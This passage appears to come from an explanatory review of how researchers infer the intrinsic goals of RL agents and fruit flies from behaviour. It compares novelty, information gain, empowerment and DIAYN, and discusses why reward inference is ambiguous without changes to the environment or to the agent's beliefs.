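Input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95 across 26 combinations of agent and game, so these recordings could barely have distinguished an agent that wanted novelty from one that wanted information. Empowerment was easier to separate, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.55 with the other two.

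The high correlation is partly due to the games. In over 80% of cases, the same image and action always led to the same next image. With so little randomness, seeing new things is almost the same as learning new facts. Matusch and colleagues also counted each transition only once when calculating information gain, which makes the measure more like a count of new experiences. A noise source that kept producing new images would separate the objectives.

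The shortcut fails more directly in Minecraft, where the agent that moved at random had the highest input entropy and the highest information gain, because turning the camera was enough to produce many different images. The random agent also had the highest empowerment in Breakout, where nearly every action moves the paddle. An observer who inferred goals from these totals would have concluded that the random agent, which had no goal, was the most curious.

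The likelihood method avoids this error because it tests whether the agent chose the actions that would bring more of something, not how much the agent ended up with. A random agent in Minecraft collects many new images, but it is no more likely to turn towards a new view than towards an old one.

Matusch and colleagues also compared the agents with human players by measuring how many images both had seen. This similarity correlated at 0.89 with input entropy and 0.79 with information gain, but only 0.67 with the game's score. The high correlation with input entropy is compatible with the finding that people seek novelty, but it is much weaker evidence, because any agent that reaches more of a game will tend to see more of what people saw.

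### Comparing twenty motivations with fruit flies

Another way to test candidate goals is to train an agent on each one and see which agent behaves most like the animal. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, did this for fruit flies with 20 intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, disagreement between models, random network distillation, learning progress and several kinds of empowerment. Every agent controlled the same simulated fly body and, ten times a second, chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. After 50 million decisions of training, the researchers turned off the agents' learning and placed them on a virtual ball in the dark, to match an experiment with nine real flies.

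Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. Some of the others matched the flies' average balance between left and right turns but not the variation between individual flies. The best overall match was DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"). It rewards an agent for having several distinct styles of behaviour that a network can distinguish using what the agent senses, and for acting as randomly as possible within each style.

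The researchers also had brain recordings from the flies. Activity in one region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted the turn's direction 66.5% of the time, while the fly's movements over the same period predicted it 60.5% of the time. For the DIAYN agents, the network's internal activity predicted the direction 82.1% of the time and movement predicted it 74.7% of the time. Both figures are well above those for the flies, but the ratio between them is the same, at about 1.10. The researchers conclude that average behaviour and its predictability were not enough to tell the candidates apart, and that they also needed the brain recordings and the differences between individuals.

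This comparison provides less evidence about noise. The flies and agents were in darkness with no source of randomness to approach or avoid, so rewards that differ mainly in how they treat noise were hard to tell apart. A reward may also have matched the flies poorly because training on it went badly. The likelihood method's weakness is that it assumes the agent pursues its goal competently, apart from the randomness in the softmax.

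### How a good fit can mislead

A comparison of likelihoods will always produce a best-fitting goal, even if the true goal isn't on the list. If Modirshanechi and colleagues had tested only models that seek surprise, seek information gain or have no intrinsic reward, information gain would probably have fitted best, and people's visits to the random region would have looked like a desire to learn. Simulating the best-fitting model helps to detect such an omission, because the model's behaviour may still differ from the record, but simulation can't identify the missing goal. In a noise test, the list should at least include novelty, a liking for changing pictures, a mistaken belief that the pictures are useful, and random choice.

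A wrong model of the agent's beliefs can lead an experimenter to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the agent watches the loop on 90 of 100 steps. If it already knows the loop, this is strong evidence that its goal is to see flicker, but if it doesn't, an agent that seeks surprise would do the same. An experimenter who infers both the agent's knowledge and its goal from the record can therefore explain the record with either goal. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a method that estimates rewards and beliefs together. Without further assumptions, the method can't distinguish an agent that finds an outcome very rewarding from one that is too optimistic about reaching it.

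Wei and colleagues deal with this by assuming in advance that the agent's model of the world is fairly accurate. That may be reasonable for an expert driver, but a noise test depends on exactly what the agent knows. It is safer to measure the agent's knowledge in a separate prediction task and use the result to set its beliefs in the fit.

The human study has a similar problem. Its information-gain model learned the results of each disk at each image separately, but a person might have noticed after a few clicks that all the random images work alike, which would have left much less to learn. A model that generalized in this way would have made different predictions and might have fitted the behaviour better or worse.

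Rawat and Rust show that a record of choices determines little by itself. In a problem with ten states and two actions, ten numbers describe behaviour completely, one probability for each state. By their count, it takes 211 numbers to specify the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind that behaviour, so many combinations must produce the same choices. A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes each action always fits perfectly, which amounts to saying that the agent likes doing whatever it does.

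This ambiguity also extends to rewards that don't affect optimal behaviour. Changing the situation often removes it, but collecting more data from the same situation doesn't. Two rewards that explain the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another where actions have different consequences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. The proof concerns rewards for states and actions, and it requires the observer to know what the agent believes about each environment. For goals about beliefs, the corresponding step is to change what the agent knows, as in the switch from noise to the learned loop. Nobody appears to have proved how many such changes are enough.
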